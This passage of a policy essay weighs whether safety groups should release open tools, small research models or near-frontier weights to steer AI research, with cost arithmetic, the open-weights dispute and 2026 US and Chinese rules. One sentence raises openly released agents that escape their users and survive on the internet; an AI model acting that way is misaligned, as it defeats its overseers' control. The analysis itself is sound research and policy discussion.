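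The trade is easy to quantify. Suppose dangerous AI would otherwise arrive in 66 months, and public tools bring it forward to 60. Safety researchers would then have to do 66 months' work in 60, so the tools would have to make them at least

66 ÷ 60 = 1.10

times as productive. A 10% improvement is a fairly low bar for good tools. But the calculation covers only research, and other preparations, such as writing and passing laws, would also lose six months and gain little from the tools.

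*Open source AI has been vital for alignment* (Millidge, 2023) makes the strongest case that openness helps safety more than capabilities. Companies can test architectures, collect data and build products with their own closed models or through an API. Alignment researchers usually need the weights to examine a model's internal activity or change how it behaves. Restricting open models would therefore slow alignment research more than capabilities research.

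Millidge imagines that everyone had stopped releasing large language models in 2019, leaving BERT as the latest one available. Researchers could still have studied BERT and image networks, but almost none of the interpretability work on GPT-2 and Llama would have happened. Millidge estimates that the large companies employed at most a few hundred people on these problems in 2023, and their projects tended to resemble one another. Thousands of students and hobbyists could try more varied ideas. These numbers are guesses, but the CSET study of research on open models supports the point that people outside companies need model weights for much of their work.

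Millidge's conclusion depended on open models trailing the leading companies "by a significant margin". It would change if open models began to push the frontier, or if someone openly released the code for agents that could escape their users and survive independently on the internet. Closed models still lead. On 3 December 2026, the closed Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on Raschka's chosen index and the open Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. But a lead of about three months is small, so Millidge's argument now supports releasing a small model much more clearly than releasing one near the frontier.

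The more successfully a group promotes a particular design, the more it also speeds up the development of stronger models. Academics are more likely to adopt a design that also learns efficiently, as Olmo Hybrid does, but companies can use the same efficiency to train stronger models. Weight-sparse transformers hardly speed up anyone's progress because they are inefficient, which is also why few people want them. A group could look for a design that performs as well as a transformer but is no better or cheaper, though such a design would offer less to researchers who don't care about safety.

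Some tools can speed up progress too. In October 2026 DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its own models. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, think it is probably far more efficient for those models than the usual open programs, and expect prices to fall as other companies adopt it. Software like this makes a model cheaper to use for any purpose, including a harmful one. A program for inspecting a model's internal features is much less useful to someone who only wants to run the model.

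### What if the group backs the wrong design?

A design can fail to justify the effort if leading companies never use it, or if they use it and find it no safer. One reason to expect that they won't use it is what AI researchers call the Bitter Lesson, the observation that general methods using more computing power tend to beat methods that rely on structure people have built in. The reader who replied about H3 thought this applied to almost every attempt to add structure to neural networks. Designs that aim to be readable often add structure, such as Steerling-8B's labelled concepts. A group that changed only the training data would be less exposed to this problem.

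How much the failure would cost depends on how much of the work remains useful. Let p be the chance that the design prevails, and t the share of the work's value that survives if it doesn't. If a year of research on the winning design is worth 1, then a year on the favoured design is worth, on average,

p + (1 − p) × t

If a released design has a 10% chance of success and 20% of the research's value would survive its failure, the expected share of value kept is 0.28. Doubling the chance of success raises this to only 0.36, while raising the surviving share to 60% raises it to 0.64. For a long shot, how much of the research transfers to other designs therefore matters more than the chance of success.

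The alternative is to improve tools that work on whichever design prevails. Suppose a year of work on these general tools is worth half as much as a year on tools made for the winner. If the favoured design again has a 10% chance of success, work on it would have to keep about 44% of its research value when the design loses to match the general tools. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the general tools are the safer choice unless the group has good evidence that its methods transfer.

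There is some evidence both ways on whether research on one architecture stays useful for later ones. One participant in the LessWrong discussion says that language models, like image networks, build complex features out of simpler ones, so an idea from one architecture helped researchers understand another. Another participant says older work on recurrent networks is of little use for capabilities because transformers replaced them. Recurrent layers have since returned in a different form in hybrid models, so even a sensible judgement about which work is obsolete can turn out to be wrong.

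A design that becomes the default and then proves no safer could do more damage than one that nobody adopts. Researchers would have built their software and comparisons around it, and switching would be hard because a design becomes more useful as more people adopt it. People might also trust it because of its reputation, but Basu and colleagues found with Steerling-8B that readable concepts don't guarantee control.

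Steering also works against a benefit Millidge sees in openness, which is that many people try unrelated ideas. If thousands of students move to one alternative architecture, they may just replace one shared default with another. Millidge acknowledges that the case for open models leaves out opportunity cost because it is so hard to measure. Opportunity cost may be the largest drawback of a release meant to redirect other people's research. Releasing a matching ordinary transformer would reduce it, as long as people tested their methods on both designs.

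### Who gets to steer a field?

Even if a safety group picked the right design, other people might object to it choosing for them. They have a point, because a default limits people who never chose it, such as a student who has to use the model earlier papers used. But nobody has to download a free model, and companies already influence research this way for commercial reasons. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* points out that Nvidia, a prominent supporter of open models, gains when many companies train and run AI but none is strong enough to develop its own chips.

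Safety groups face particular suspicion because of the dispute over open weights. In late July 2026, almost every big name in AI signed public letters about open weights and American leadership, with one notable exception (Willison, 2026). *Open Questions On Open Weights* names Anthropic as the most notable company missing from the letter in favour of open weights. Anthropic had said it supported open-weight models "that don't have dangerous capabilities", which the essay describes as ambiguous because the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Because the other side had no obvious leader, some supporters of open weights suspected AI safety advocates, which the essay calls a reasonable inference.

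Supporters of openness often worry about who will control AI. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change told MIT Technology Review that the clearest argument for open models is to prevent a mass concentration of power. Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, warns of "digital feudalism", in which people depend on services that they can't inspect, adapt or control. Someone with these concerns might welcome a model that is easier to inspect, but not if the group releasing it were also campaigning to keep stronger models closed.

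A group would be wise to say that it wants to influence research, as Google DeepMind did with Gemma Scope. If researchers discovered the aim later, they would have good reason to distrust the model and the claims about its safety. The group could also publish everything needed to check those claims. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases, and none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Full publication would therefore distinguish a safety group from most of the companies whose models researchers now use.

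### Will governments allow it?

A week after the June 2026 order to Anthropic, Lambert and Xu (2026) warned in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* that further US rules might ban open models, deliberately or by accident. Some officials wanted to restrict open models because the leading ones are Chinese, but they did not ask for a complete ban. In September, Mozilla's chief technology officer wrote that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

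The government has chosen narrower measures instead. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a combination of limits on government purchasing, support for American open models and technical defences against distillation (training one model on another's output). For example, the Department of Homeland Security issued an order in October excluding DeepSeek and its models from purchases by federal civilian agencies. Brand and Lambert note that nobody knows whether the order covers models trained on DeepSeek's output, such as Nvidia's Nemotron models.

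China is considering controls of its own. In July, Li (2026) reported in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* that Beijing was weighing restrictions on model weights, training data and chip designs. In October, the Ministry of Commerce proposed requiring developers to get approval before sharing frontier models and some other technologies internationally. Open-source technologies would be approved automatically, so Brand and Lambert consider alarm about the proposal overblown. They also report the view that the rule would set up a system that China could later tighten.

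None of these measures would directly stop a university or non-profit from releasing a small model with a new design, but some could affect how the group trains it. Developers often train small models on answers from stronger ones, a practice called distillation. If a group used DeepSeek's answers, federal agencies might not be able to buy products based on its model. Claude's reasoning has also become harder to use, because Anthropic introduced new defences against distillation in October.

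Tighter Chinese controls could create an opportunity for a safety group with its own model. If Alibaba could no longer release Qwen abroad, researchers elsewhere would need a new default model and would be unusually willing to consider other designs. They might also turn to whichever American company had a good model ready. The safety group couldn't count on this happening, but it would benefit from having a finished model with working software if it did.

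Releasing near-frontier weights is much more likely to require permission in future. *AI #179 Part 2* argues that no law can both let anyone publish any open model and deal with catastrophic risks. If legislators agree, they will probably require checks before release, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench ineffective rules but waiting for better evidence may leave society exposed. Waiting is riskier when releases are irreversible. If a group plans to spend several years promoting a near-frontier model, the law could change before it releases the second version.

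The table compares these costs for three kinds of release.

| Cost | Tools for studying models | Small research models | Near-frontier weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Very low, because they give a model no new abilities | Low while people can download much stronger models | High, and nobody can undo it |
| Faster capability progress | Low to moderate, and higher for software that makes models cheaper to train or run | Moderate if the design is efficient, otherwise low | High, because companies can build on the model directly |
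| A wrong bet | Low if the tools work on several architectures | Moderate, mostly in researchers' time | High, in both money and researchers' time |
| Objections to steering | Few, since people can keep using the models they prefer | Some, especially if the group hides its aim | Many, from people who fear misuse and people who distrust safety groups |
| Legal obstacles | None of the 2026 measures target them | Few, apart from uncertainty about distilled models | Likely to grow, with approval before release a real possibility |
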